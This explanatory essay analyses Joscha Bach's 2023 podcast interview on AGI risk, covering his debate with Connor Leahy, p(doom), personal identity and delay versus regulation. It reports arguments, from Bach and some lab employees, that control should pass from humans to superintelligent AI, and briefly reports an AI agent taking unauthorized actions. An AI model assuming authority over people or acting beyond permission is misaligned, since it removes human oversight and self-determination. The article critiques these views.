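# Joscha Bach's 2023 interview on The Inside View: why he does not fear artificial general intelligence

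## The interview and the debate that led to it

In 2023 Michaël Trazzi, host of the podcast The Inside View, interviewed the German cognitive scientist Joscha Bach for about three hours on whether artificial intelligence (AI) threatens humanity. He published the conversation, with a full transcript, as *Joscha Bach on how to stop worrying and love AI*. They recorded it that summer in a group house in Berkeley, California, a few days after Bach tweeted that *Barbie* was a much better film than *Oppenheimer*. After they talked about the atomic bomb, Trazzi asked whether Bach feared a race to build powerful AI or thought that the sooner it came the better. "Neither," Bach replied. "I don't know why I should be afraid of AGI." He expects machines to surpass people and thinks this will probably turn out well. He is more troubled that almost nobody is trying to build AI that is conscious and can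 share purposes with human beings.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do, or more. Many who study it consider it an existential risk, meaning that it could cause humanity to die out or permanently lose control of its future. Alignment is the work of making an AI's aims fit some standard, usually what people intend or value. Trazzi gave the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. An aligned robot brings the coffee without harming the vase or the baby on the way, even though its owner did not think to mention them. Bach agrees that an AI needs something to align with, but he doubts that it should be human wishes, because he considers people short-lived, selfish and rather stupid.

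### Bach, Trazzi and Leahy

Bach was born in Weimar in 1973 and earned his doctorate at Osnabrück. Researchers know him best for MicroPsi, a cognitive architecture, or computer model of how the parts of a mind work together. In MicroPsi, an agent's perceptions, emotions and goals together determine what it does. Edge's biography, *Joscha Bach*, places him at the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Program for Evolutionary Dynamics. He was later a principal researcher at Intel Labs, and discussed machine consciousness in that role on the podcast Cyber Security Inside. When Jim Rutt introduced him in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 083*, early in 2023, he was a research fellow at the Thistledown Foundation and had written *Principles of Synthetic Intelligence*. He has since become head of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness. Rutt announced in the show's *Transcript of EP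 306* that he was becoming the institute's chairman.

Early in the interview, Bach told Trazzi that the subject is "about agency, not about intelligence". By agency he meant the ability to change the future, which living things use to keep themselves going. He probably made this correction because he had long worked on artificial agents with motives.

Trazzi runs The Inside View, a podcast and YouTube channel of interviews about AI. He thinks that stopping AI completely is impossible but that slowing it down somewhat is desirable. He argued for this view throughout the interview, although he had promised at the start that there would be no debate.

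The third person involved, Connor Leahy, was not present at the interview. Leahy is chief executive of Conjecture, an alignment company, and a co-founder of EleutherAI, which trained openly available language models. His biography on VoiceRank describes him as the main spokesperson of the alignment movement. That overstates his role, but he was certainly one of the movement's most visible figures in 2023. Bach speaks of Leahy's technical work with respect. He cited Leahy to Trazzi as proof that a student could look at GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, decide that the algorithms were not so hard to understand, and train something roughly comparable.

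### The debate of June 2023

Bach and Leahy debated on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, which released the video, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Joscha Bach and Connor Leahy [HQ VERSION]* (2023), on 19 June. That same week Leahy was the guest on Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), where the questions included why the danger might come soon and why people could not simply switch off an AI that got out of hand.

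According to timestamped quotations that a listener posted under the video, Bach opened by saying that AGI was very likely to arrive within the speakers' lifetimes, quite possibly very soon. He called this one of the most exciting developments in the history of philosophy and science. According to the producers' summary of the podcast version, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Joscha Bach and Connor Leahy on AI risk* (2023), he also considered global control of AI unrealistic, because regulation may deal with some concerns but cannot stop progress. He held that individuals settle their own values, so nobody can write down a single set of "human values" and align a machine to it on behalf of everyone.

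Leahy began somewhere much more personal. "I don't want my mom to die," the listener's notes have him saying, and he went on to say the same of himself, of the host and of Bach. He cared about his friends and family having a good time, and not about the unfolding of thermodynamic processes. The wording is probably close to what he said, since Bach recalled the remark about Leahy's mother in the later interview, as an example of an argument he rejects. (Trazzi objected that Leahy cares about more than this, and had only picked the simplest moral truth he could find.)

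The choice of starting point bears on Bach's claim that people choose their own values. Leahy conceded that people disagree about some of them, and he proposed looking for the values and priorities that most people endorse. Not wanting one's mother killed is about as good a candidate as exists. People who choose their own values will not agree on everything, but they may still agree on enough to rule out the worst outcomes, which is most of what Leahy was asking for. Bach's claim is a stronger objection to the larger ambition of giving a powerful machine a complete account of what humanity wants.

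Bach and Leahy agreed more on other matters. Both thought that much of intelligence lies outside the individual brain. Bach argued that general intelligence emerges from civilization, and Leahy pointed to tools, culture and social networks. Both were also gloomy about how civilization runs itself. Bach compared it to an "irresponsible child" with no sense of duty to its own survival. Leahy said that "by default, humanity ends in ruin", and that the same is true of any intelligent species that cannot coordinate.

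Bach and Leahy even wanted the same future. Bach hoped that people and AGI could live in harmony once they had a shared purpose. In his closing statement, Leahy said he liked the same outcomes and that living side by side with a "beautiful nice AGI" would be awesome. "Unfortunately, I just think you don't get there by default," he added. By default, he said, an AGI with more or less random values wins, or several do and then coordinate against humanity, and nobody gets a second try. He thought people could still avoid this with enough time and effort, and he advised anyone who thought they couldn't to spend time with their family until it was over.

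Leahy and Bach agreed that humanity coordinates badly, but they drew opposite conclusions. Leahy took it as a reason to fix coordination before building something more capable than ourselves. Bach told Trazzi that AI may fix it. If everyone who makes a decision could ask a reliable machine how it would affect the species, he argued, humanity might become coherent for the first time. This depends on the machine being reliable, which Leahy thinks doesn't happen automatically.

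Trazzi found the exchange too short and invited Bach to continue it in more depth. He also read out Leahy's warning that Bach himself would die if nobody did the work of making AGI safe. The debate with Leahy appears to be the only documented case of Bach arguing at length against an alignment researcher. Bach had discussed the path to aligned AGI with the physicist Anthony Aguirre in the Future of Life Institute's *Joscha Bach and Anthony Aguirre on Digital Physics* (2021), but that was a conversation rather than a debate, and it also covered physics and consciousness.

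### "A longtermist doomer who thinks AGI is good"

About a year before the interview, Trazzi had drawn Bach into an argument by making a joke "political compass" of opinion on AI, based on the internet meme that sorts people into four coloured quadrants. One axis showed whether a person thought AGI would have good outcomes by default, and the other whether they expected it within five or ten years. Such charts were popular at the time. Scene Wiki's *Michael Trazzi* includes a passage about them from the blog Astral Codex Ten, with a favourite by Rob Bensinger that Trazzi had slightly edited.

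Trazzi put Bach among the doomers on his own chart, next to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known of them. "Doomer" is an informal name for someone who thinks AI will probably destroy or displace humanity. Trazzi admitted that he had made the chart in a few hours and had heard Bach speak for perhaps an hour. Bach replied online that he was not sure how he felt about it, and that he identified as "a longtermist doomer who thinks AGI is good".

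He told Trazzi that he is a doomer in the sense that he expects humans, at some point, to share the planet with systems that are smarter, more awake and more conscious than they are. He expects those systems to make many of the decisions that unaugmented people make now, and he thinks AGI is good because he expects their decisions to be better than ours. He didn't explain "longtermist", which usually describes someone who gives great weight to the distant future, but the word fits his reasoning on evolutionary timescales.

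Bach predicts that control will pass from humans to machines, and he welcomes this, though many of his opponents would count it as an existential catastrophe. He and the doomers therefore disagree partly about which outcomes are desirable. They also disagree about whether the new decision-makers will treat people well, a question of fact that Bach's label leaves open. Leahy could accept the "doomer" half of the label almost as it stands and reject the other half.

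Trazzi found Bach hard to place on his later charts. On a six-by-six grid, he put Bach in the far lower left, in a corner for people whose views he did not really understand. On another chart, he gave Bach a separate axis for concern about artificial sentience and placed him further out than Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who declared in 2022 that the company's chatbot was sentient. Bach disliked being grouped with Lemoine, who he thinks talked himself into mistaking a simulation of consciousness for the real thing. Asked where he belonged on the first chart, Bach chose a spot between the scientist and writer Michael Nielsen and the pseudonymous commentator Roon, on the side of those who expect AGI to go well.

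### What Bach forecasts

Bach's followers on Reddit and Twitter most wanted to know when AGI would come. Bach said that it could happen any day, or take 80 years, and that he leaned towards the next few years. That range rules out very little, so his lean towards an early date is the most informative part of his answer. He was open to the view that existing systems already qualified in some sense, because he had seen ChatGPT write better press releases, and even better code, than some of his former colleagues. When Trazzi tried to get a firmer number by asking what timeline Bach's life plans implied, Bach said that he had ADHD and didn't really make plans.

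Bach thought AGI would likely be good for humanity, though he said too many factors interact for clear predictions. He called it extremely unlikely that a disaster would wipe out life on Earth and leave nothing behind. The scenario doomers usually have in mind, in which an AGI deliberately destroys humanity, was "possible, but it's not super likely". These statements are milder than his reply that he had no reason for fear. Elsewhere in the interview he also said he worried that AIs would fight one another and human players before they could work out whether to cooperate with us, and wreck the planet in the process. Two years later, Benzinga's *Delaying Artificial Intelligence The Real Existential Risk Says Joscha Bach* reported that he still thought climate change, super-volcanoes and humanity's own failure to look after its survival were more likely to kill us than a runaway algorithm.

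Trazzi then asked for Bach's "p(doom)", the probability he gave to catastrophe from any cause, and separately for the probability of catastrophe from AI. Bach answered "one", on a long enough timescale. *Varieties of Doom*, whose author used to answer 12 percent, criticizes the term for combining several different ideas, and says that at some point people who gave a figure above 10 percent came to be considered doomers.

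The transcript has errors throughout, such as "odd" for "ought" and "compute" where Bach must have said "compete", and in this passage it attributes some lines to the wrong speaker. The question about p(doom) appears under Bach's name, although Trazzi is plainly asking it. The follow-up, "Let's say in like a hundred years", also appears under Bach's name but is almost certainly Trazzi again, trying to get a usable answer. Reading that line as Bach's would turn his answer of "one" into a prediction he did not make, that humanity is certain to be doomed within a century.

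Bach's answer of "one" is a poor answer because almost everybody could give it. If the chance of a final catastrophe is the same every year, *h*, then the chance that it has happened within *t* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*t*. The risk over a century is about 1 percent if *h* is one in ten thousand and about 63 percent if *h* is one in a hundred, but both figures approach one as *t* grows without limit. Bach's answer thus fits both someone who thinks the next hundred years are nearly safe and someone who thinks humanity will probably not survive them. Trazzi had made much the same point earlier, when Bach said that our species is dead by default. Trazzi said this was a much bigger claim about the next one or two hundred years than about the next few million.

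When asked the follow-up question about a century, Bach said he was not sure it made a difference, because even in the best case we gradually evolve into something too far from the human condition for us to care about. He immediately added that this would not be bad, so it can't be what the questioner feared. People who ask for a p(doom) mostly want to know whether they and their children are likely to be killed, and how much of that risk comes from AI. Bach gave no figure for either. When Trazzi suggested fifty-fifty, Bach replied that evolution tends towards complexity, which tends to reduce friction, including suffering and violence.

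He held back on principle. He told Trazzi that mapping the range of possible futures matters more than betting on one of them, though he granted that anyone who has to make a decision must place such a bet. Bach has made that kind of decision himself, about whether to build AGI quickly, slowly or not yet.

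## Death, personal identity and AI as the next stage of life

Bach is optimistic about AGI partly because he expects a poor future without it. He told Trazzi that people die and that a civilization like ours does not last. He also thinks that the self people fear losing is a fiction, and that a change as large as AGI has happened before, when life on Earth evolved photosynthesis, and turned out well. Trazzi challenged him on each of these points, and Bach did not always answer directly.

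### Dead by default

In the interview, Bach compared humanity to locusts. Locusts are normally harmless grasshoppers, but they can switch to a mode in which they breed much faster and strip the land of food for years. As Bach understood it, once enough of them have switched, the rest must do the same or find everything eaten. They all end up worse off, though no single locust could have done better by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Bach supposed that a mutation causes the switch, and he invited listeners to correct his biology. Crowding is the actual cause, but his argument about the dilemma does not depend on this detail.

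Bach thinks people are caught in the same trap. Humanity grew from hundreds of millions to billions within a few generations, and he doubts anyone can make its current way of life stable. A country could choose to consume less, but other countries, or groups inside it, would use technology to take more and overtake it. Nobody can restrain all of them, so consumption rises until it ends in a crash.

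Bach's argument includes no date for the crash, and Trazzi's objection was about the date. Bach granted that living conditions are better than at other times in history and still improving, and doubted only that this could go on forever. Trazzi accepted that climate change is a real problem but thought it far too weak a basis for such fatalism, and he saw AI as the main danger. He asked how likely it was that half of humanity would die within 50 years from causes other than AI. "I cannot put any numbers on this," Bach said, because too many factors interact. That is a reasonable answer about the next 50 years, but without an estimate Bach cannot argue that going without AGI is riskier than building it.

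The prisoner's dilemma may also be easier to escape than Bach suggests. Later in the interview he described two ways out. A regulator can punish cheats, as the police do when they enforce a speed limit, or the same partners can play repeatedly. Countries have no police force above them, so his worry still applies, but as a problem of international enforcement that people might partly solve.

Bach also used "dead by default" in different senses as the conversation went on. At first he meant that our species is not the kind that lasts tens of millions of years. When Trazzi questioned this, he said he meant the end of a peaceful, well-fed technological civilization, not necessarily extinction. When Trazzi asked what evidence would change his mind, he said that he could be wrong in many ways, but that each of us will still most likely die of old age. Of these three outcomes, only individual death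 is close to certain, and it is unrelated to his comparison of humans to locusts.

### "You die, Joscha"

Trazzi read out a warning from Leahy, who agreed that it would be good if everyone had a pocket AGI fully aligned with human values, but said somebody would have to work out how to build one. Leahy warned, "If you don't do that, you die, Joscha, you die." Bach replied that he expected to die within the next 30 years or so anyway. He said Trazzi would certainly die too without AGI, but might or might not die with it.

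This answer doesn't address Leahy's warning about people dying early and all together. An early death takes away the years a person would otherwise have had. Bach, who was about 50, would have lost about 30 years by his own estimate, and a small child would lose 70 or more. Eventual death doesn't make those years less valuable, just as it doesn't make killing a healthy man of 50 a minor offence.

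By Bach's own reasoning, the death of everyone would be worse than the sum of these losses. He told Trazzi that his parents are content to die once they have done what their generation had to do, and that he feels the same because he belongs to a family line that continues through his children. This is a humane way to think about dying, but it depends on the children surviving.

Bach's other point, that AGI offers people their one chance of not dying, has a more careful defender. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery. A patient who refuses the operation will die of the disease, so the risk of surgery has to be set against the risk of doing nothing. Bostrom assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. He also assumes that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's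 yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If launching it kills everyone with probability *x*, the launch raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on how good the medicine turns out to be. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the acceptable risk would fall to 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent.

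Bostrom deliberately counts only people who already exist, not future generations, so a gamble with a 96 percent chance of ending humanity would pass his test. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic complained that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he would not argue that this is the correct moral stance, only that it may be one part of a better one. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for hurrying "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI may kill him before he reaches 65.

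Bostrom's calculation gives mortal people a reason to accept some risk from AGI if it would lengthen their lives. Bach's reply to Leahy sounds indifferent to dying early, which the calculation does not justify.

### The self as a story

Bach's more radical reason for calm was that he believed people have no lasting self to lose. He brought up uploading, or moving a mind from the brain into a computer. When Trazzi called this a separate question, Bach replied that we are already uploaded "on a monkey brain". In his account, the brain creates a story about a person and uses it to steer the body. The story is useful because somebody has to live with yesterday's decisions and make decisions for tomorrow, but nothing underneath it stays the same. Each morning, he said, a new person wakes from deep sleep with the memories of the one who went to bed, and could just as well wake up in some other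 material. He concluded that people who see this lose their fear of death.

Bach has said similar things elsewhere. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Joscha Bach*, he describes the self as an agent that the mind creates once its model of the world is finished. He told Cyber Security Inside that "we stop existing as soon as we fall asleep".

Even if Bach is right about all this, death may still take something away. Pain, friendship and a child's growing up can matter whether or not a single unchanging self experiences them, and Bach behaves as though they do. Trazzi offered him ten dollars to let Trazzi kill the family dog and then erase everyone's memory of having owned one. Bach refused, even though nobody would have missed the dog. He also said there are people he would die for.

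Taken literally, the idea that a new person wakes up every morning makes extinction look worse. A catastrophe during the night would prevent some eight billion new people from existing the next day, along with all those who would have followed them. Bach's view may comfort somebody who is facing death, but it doesn't help somebody decide whether to put other people at risk of death.

Bach's account of uploading is hard to reconcile with the rest of his view. Trazzi pointed out that copying Bach into a computer is different from growing up in a body. Bach suggested that a mind might not need to copy itself, because it could gradually move into a new material until it did most of its thinking there. It would do this through a much stronger form of the resonance between two people who share a feeling. But if there is no identity to carry across, a gradual move has no advantage over making a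 copy or building a new mind from scratch. Bach seems to accept something like this. He said that once people are fully liberated they will all become the same entity, and it won't matter which of them used to be Elon Musk.

Trazzi doubted that people would ever merge into one agent. In an essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions the much milder idea that most humans would arrive at similar values if they reflected long enough. He calls it a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". One of his examples is the split between classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible. The two groups have similar backgrounds and styles of thought, but with unlimited power the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss,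 while the negative utilitarians would empty it.

Trazzi concluded from Bach's view that without the fear of death, nobody has to worry about AI. "Of course, you don't have to worry about AI," Bach said. He considers worry a choice and asked whether it helps. Trazzi answered that it does, because people who worry are more likely to notice a risk and work on it. He said he wants to feel fear if the world is dangerous. Bach objected that anyone can go outside, get run over by a car and spend the rest of their life in pain. Trazzi asked how likely that was and guessed one in a thousand or less.

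Trazzi makes the stronger argument in this exchange. Bach said that people should want the "most appropriate and helpful emotions for what matters to you", but whether fear of AI is appropriate depends on how dangerous AI is, which a theory of the self can't settle. Bach also said that making people worry is a way to control them, as cults do. Trazzi replied that optimists can do the same when they lobby for investment and against regulation. In The Vance Crowe Podcast's *Joscha Bach on AI, Religious War, and Cyber Animism* (2026), Bach still says that people should not be afraid. According to the show's summary, he now argues that AI creates more jobs than it removes and that most of the fear comes from media companies whose business is under threat. Those claims at least concern what AI does, but they don't address extinction.

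### Photosynthesis and the button

Trazzi asked whether Bach would let his wife and children die if a thousand AGIs, with a much fuller experience of the world, came into being in exchange. Bach answered by asking him to imagine being an early microbe, clever enough to notice that some of its fellows were experimenting with photosynthesis. Life at the time was mostly thin films and organisms that fed on chemicals around undersea vents. Photosynthesis would displace many of them, and it would be horrible. Bach asked whether the microbe should request a delay of a few billion years. If it had got its way, there would be no plants, no animals to eat them and no people. Bach thinks a world without AGI would be impoverished in the same way.

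Trazzi liked the analogy and admitted that it had briefly won him over. He then imagined that the microbe could press a button with a 10 percent chance of turning it into the new kind of life and a 90 percent chance of killing everyone. He didn't think it would press the button. Bach didn't dispute the figures or say what odds he would accept. He talked instead about Fangorn, the ancient forest in *The Lord of the Rings*, and about how little humans do for the rest of life on Earth. He thinks humans are at best something like a tapeworm to it.

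Bach could have given a better answer. Trazzi supplied the odds, and Bach himself thinks it unlikely that AGI will wipe out humanity. Even at Trazzi's odds, a microbe that cared about life in general might press. If failure leaves nothing, a 10% chance of success makes pressing better than never pressing when the richer future is worth more than ten times life as it is. Someone comparing bacteria with a civilization could easily think it is worth that much.

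But the microbe could also wait. If waiting raised the chance of success from 10 to 20 percent, it would double the expected value of the richer future, and the larger *V* is, the more the microbe would lose by rushing. Trazzi took this position, saying that by going too fast people might end up with only a small fraction of the value the future could hold. The value of what comes after AGI is therefore no argument for building it quickly, though whether delay would improve the odds is a separate dispute.

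The analogy is also biased toward a happy ending, because we descend from the life that photosynthesis made possible and so approve of it, whereas a transition that killed everything would have left nobody to object. As Bach pointed out, the older forms of life didn't die out, and some still live around the vents. Photosynthesis is therefore a precedent for being overshadowed, which humans might survive, but it provides little evidence about being exterminated.

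The comparison also assumes that whatever replaces us will be conscious and will make the world richer. A planet covered in machines that experience nothing would be more like the slime than the forest. Bach himself said he most fears a future without conscious AI. When Trazzi asked whether AIs will make the right decisions by default, Bach said no. He expects "stupid AI" first, and compared the systems of 2023 to golems, the clay figures of Jewish legend that follow whatever script someone puts under their tongue. With the wrong script, they may be hard to stop. The photosynthesis argument therefore applies to an AGI that Bach hopes for, but that he said hardly anyone was trying to build.

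### Mind children and lock-in

Bach calls the successors he hopes for "mind children". Trazzi showed him a tweet in which he had written that he did not want to die, but "I want our mind children to live even more", because they would be more lucid than us and more likely to make the right decisions. Trazzi asked whether he cared about them more than about his own children. "I think that I care about all my children," Bach said. In the transcript's heading, he cares about both "equally", but that was Trazzi's word, and Bach neither accepted nor rejected it. He still hadn't said what should happen if the two kinds of children cannot both live, as in Trazzi's question about the thousand AGIs.

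In *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)*, Liron Shapira, host of the show Doom Debates, does not object in principle to a future without biological humans, but he is particular about what succeeds them. He thinks people who welcome such a future tend to "open the door too wide" and end up endorsing whatever conquers everything, even if it is no more valuable than a cancer. His opponent, Lumpenspace, replied much as Bach might have. Lumpenspace argued that an *Australopithecus*, one of our ape-like ancestors, would have found a modern city terrifying, and was glad that it had no chance to impose its values on us.

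Shapira responded by asking how much values can change before they are lost. He guessed that if everyone who ever lived could hear a full description of modern life, at least a fifth of them would dislike parts of it but approve of the whole. A good successor should pass a similar test with us. Nobody can run the survey, but Shapira at least offers a way to tell a good successor from a bad one, which the story of photosynthesis does not.

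Bach also makes a moral argument against people who would rather keep the world human. He says that humans prevent other intelligent species from emerging, as the dinosaurs held back the mammals until the meteor struck. He considers keeping humanity in its "primitive current state" a form of lock-in, which means fixing the world in one condition so that it can't improve later. He compares this to a tribal chieftain who forbids technological society because it would spoil his people's relationship with nature, and condemns their descendants to drought, hunger and the deaths of most of their children. Bach would excuse the chieftain only if the chieftain knew no better. He says Trazzi is also likely to lock in a future full of suffering, because without AGI living things will keep adapting through evolution, with its pain and death, when they could be redesigning themselves.

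Trazzi said he did not want that. "I also want a cool post-transhumanist future," he told Bach, meaning one in which technology has taken people far beyond the present human condition. He had already said that even a complete hundred-year ban on AI would be a bad outcome. Some of the most pessimistic writers also stop short of what Bach describes. Bostrom notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a global ban on advanced AI with no end date but still seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.

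Bach's charge is fair against anyone who wants today's world to last forever, but Trazzi did not want that. Extinction would also be a form of lock-in, and so would a planet controlled by one of Bach's golems. Unlike a bad law, these are outcomes that later generations could not undo.

### Handing over decisions

Yudkowsky wants the future to inherit human values in detail because he thinks value is fragile. For instance, a powerful mind with all our values except our dislike of boredom might replay one perfect experience for eternity. Carlsmith asks why this argument should apply only to machines. Humans also differ from one another, and some of his friends would be happy with the endless perfect experience. If every small difference leads to disaster once a mind is powerful enough, then most people are "paperclippers" to one another, like the AI in the standard example that turns everything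 into paper clips. Each person could then trust only their present self.

Carlsmith does not believe this. He thinks plenty of humans would do far better with the future than a paperclipper would, and he distrusts the habit of asking who could safely run all of it. His argument helps Bach a little, since it suggests that being human doesn't guarantee good values. Bach had told Trazzi that people are themselves "basically paperclip maximizers." But Carlsmith's argument doesn't show that machines would have better values.

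By November 2026 the leading AI companies were arguing in public about the handover that Bach had welcomed. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Their reasoning is close to Bach's. They think that refusing control to a machine that demonstrably prevents disasters or cures disease better than people can would be as irrational as continuing to drive when self-driving cars are safer. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke in favor of human control. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

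Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him as calling it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that he opposes handing government to AI but thinks that letting it perform tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, is often desirable and will save many lives. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products.

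Other people in the industry expect a handover to AI without wanting one. In a lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described a "silent consensus" that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society. He said that people share this view because it seems inevitable to them, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) reports that an employee of a large AI lab told her permanent rule by AI was not the outcome he preferred, but he could see no other once superintelligence arrives.

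Bach thinks it would be good for the right kind of AI to take over our decisions, because he expects it to decide better than we do. Amodei objects that people should not give up self-determination for efficiency or security, so a system might make excellent decisions and still have no right to govern. Bach's arguments about death, the self and photosynthesis do not address this objection. Yet he told Trazzi that he is a classical liberal who believes people should be free to choose who they want to be and to align themselves with others. By that principle, people should have a say in whether machines take over their decisions.

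## Whether delay, regulation or safety work would help

People can influence whether machines take over only if they can slow AI down or shape it, and Bach doubts that they can. He told Trazzi that nobody can stop AGI, that slowing it down would not make it safer, and that today's regulators would block useful AI and miss the dangerous kind. He often moved between these claims within a single answer, but each needs its own argument. Even if AGI is certain to come, it might go better if it arrived ten years later, and researchers could make good use of the extra time despite incompetent regulators.

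### Nuclear weapons and the race for AGI

Bach's argument that AGI is unstoppable began with a discussion of *Oppenheimer*. He thinks nuclear weapons prevented a third world war, and that countries had to build them once they became possible because the leading powers would never have agreed to do without them. Non-proliferation, he said, only means that powers with the bomb stopped others from getting it. He argued that a country that gives up the bomb is exposed, and cited Ukraine, which gave up its weapons in return for what he called the "Belgrade Accord", a guarantee that its borders would be defended.

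Bach meant the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, whose signatories promised less than that. Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's independence and borders and not to attack it. They also promised to seek help for it from the UN Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened it with nuclear weapons. None of them agreed to fight for it. Moscow had also kept control of the launch codes, so Ukraine could not readily have fired the weapons it gave up. Russia broke its promises in 2014 and again in 2022. The correction does not undermine Bach's lesson that written assurances are worth little to a country without power of its own. But the fact that this weak agreement failed is poor evidence against a treaty that would let countries inspect one another's data centres and punish violations.

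Bach argued that AGI creates the same pressure as nuclear weapons. Whoever lacks it may have to live in a world run by whoever has it, so every major player has a reason to try to build it. This is persuasive as long as the winner controls what it has built. Unlike a bomb, which doesn't launch itself, Bach's golems might be hard to stop. A government that expected to lose control of its own AGI would have a reason to hold back regardless of what its rivals did. Late in The Inside View interview, Bach said that AI is not really comparable to nuclear weapons at this point and is much more like photosynthesis.

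He also thinks AI is harder to contain than nuclear weapons. Refining uranium or plutonium takes a large plant, but he expected people to build AI "in their basements", and hedge funds, Russia and Iran to keep developing it regardless of American law. He suspected that the models of 2023 might already be enough if somebody connected a hundred of them, with each working like an area of the brain. To prevent that, governments would have to roll back existing technology and perhaps outlaw the most powerful AI chips. Researchers might then turn to methods that can work with less data and slower hardware, as the brain does, and those could be even more dangerous.

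Trazzi, who wanted only to slow AI down, thought a limit on chips could be good. He said a leading training run already cost about $100 million and that the price was rising. Bach replied that this was the budget of a major Hollywood film. Few people can spend that much, though, so governments would have fairly few frontier developers to watch, at least until cheaper methods arrived.

Some of those developers have since slowed down by choice. Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* that OpenAI had paused training for two weeks after a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that this pause followed two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized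 actions.

Developers can therefore hold back despite competition, which Bach's nuclear analogy might suggest is impossible. But these pauses lasted only weeks and didn't bind other developers, so his doubt that one developer's restraint achieves much remains.

A rule that bound every developer might do more, but it is hard to design. In *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, Noor describes an American attempt that its sponsors presented as a way to buy time for federal safeguards. Bach dislikes such bills, and in 2026 he blamed them partly on people who think any delay postpones the day AI murders everyone. Some people who worry about AI also oppose this bill. The LessWrong essay *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* argues that a temporary halt would hardly slow AI and might provoke a backlash against more important rules. Asterisk's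 *Pausing isn't policy* objects that the moratorium would last until Congress had also dealt with electricity prices, union labour and several other matters that have little to do with safety.

### Whether waiting makes things better

Trazzi said that Yudkowsky wanted a delay so that people could build AI safely. Bach asked whether anything had ever got better because people delayed it. "It just happens later or not at all," he said. Trazzi offered nuclear war as an example, vaguely recalling an American general who had declined to fire during the Cuban missile crisis. He was probably thinking of Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet officer who opposed launching a nuclear torpedo. Bach answered that both sides had decided not to destroy the world over Cuba, and that this was not a delay because nobody had planned a war for later.

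Bach was right about that example, but drug regulation is a better one. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide until its maker supplied more evidence of its safety. While she waited, doctors abroad discovered that it caused severe birth defects, and the United States had only a few of the thousands of cases. The delay helped because people in other countries had already taken the drug. An AGI that could kill everyone would leave no other country to learn from, so researchers would have to use the delay to find the danger in advance.

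Bach preferred the examples of cars and the internet. Cars are dangerous, but he thinks slowing their development would have delayed them and made them worse. If the internet had developed more slowly, regulators would have had time to catch up, and it might have remained something like teletext, the pages of text that television sets used to display. Anyone who wanted to start a Facebook would have needed approval from an "Internet FDA" at a cost of millions or even a billion dollars. Instead, lawmakers responded to actual problems, such as child pornography, and Bach thinks their laws have worked fairly well.

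Trazzi asked whether people should wait for AI to do bad things and then decide democratically what to forbid. Bach turned to self-driving cars. He thinks people fear them too much and that they could give everyone cheap shared transport. Trazzi pressed him on whether a 90 percent chance of survival would justify switching on an AGI, or whether it would take 99 percent. Bach replied that AI was almost certain to happen, and that people could only influence who built it and how.

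Learning from accidents works for cars because a crash kills a few people and engineers can change the next model. It works less well if the first serious accident could leave no chance to correct the mistake. Bach partly acknowledged this when he said that AI could be the first technology to do more harm than good, though he would find that "somewhat surprising". His examples also don't show that safety rules ruin an industry, and Kahn argues that plenty of industries thrive under them.

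Trazzi wanted a delay so that researchers could study a model's internal activity for signs of deception, try to make it misbehave, and make it more robust. He guessed that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were two or three years ahead of everyone else, and hoped they could use that lead to work on safety. When he asked whether Bach would accept a delay in a world with a settlement on Mars and edited genomes, Bach wondered whether an AI might have a better opinion on the matter. Trazzi answered that once an AI gave better advice than Bach, there would be little time left to act on it.

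Bach thought AI research was still too slow. He feared that humanity might lose its last chance to build AGI if there were another "AI winter", a period when funding and interest collapse. For most of history nobody could spend their days thinking about how to build a mind, and he doubted that civilization would support such people for many more decades.

### A calculation about delay

The following calculation is illustrative. Let *p* be the chance of a good outcome if people build AGI now, *q* the chance if they build it after a delay, and *c* the chance that civilization loses the ability to build it in the meantime. If only a good outcome with AGI counts, delay is better when

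*q*(1 − *c*) > *p*.

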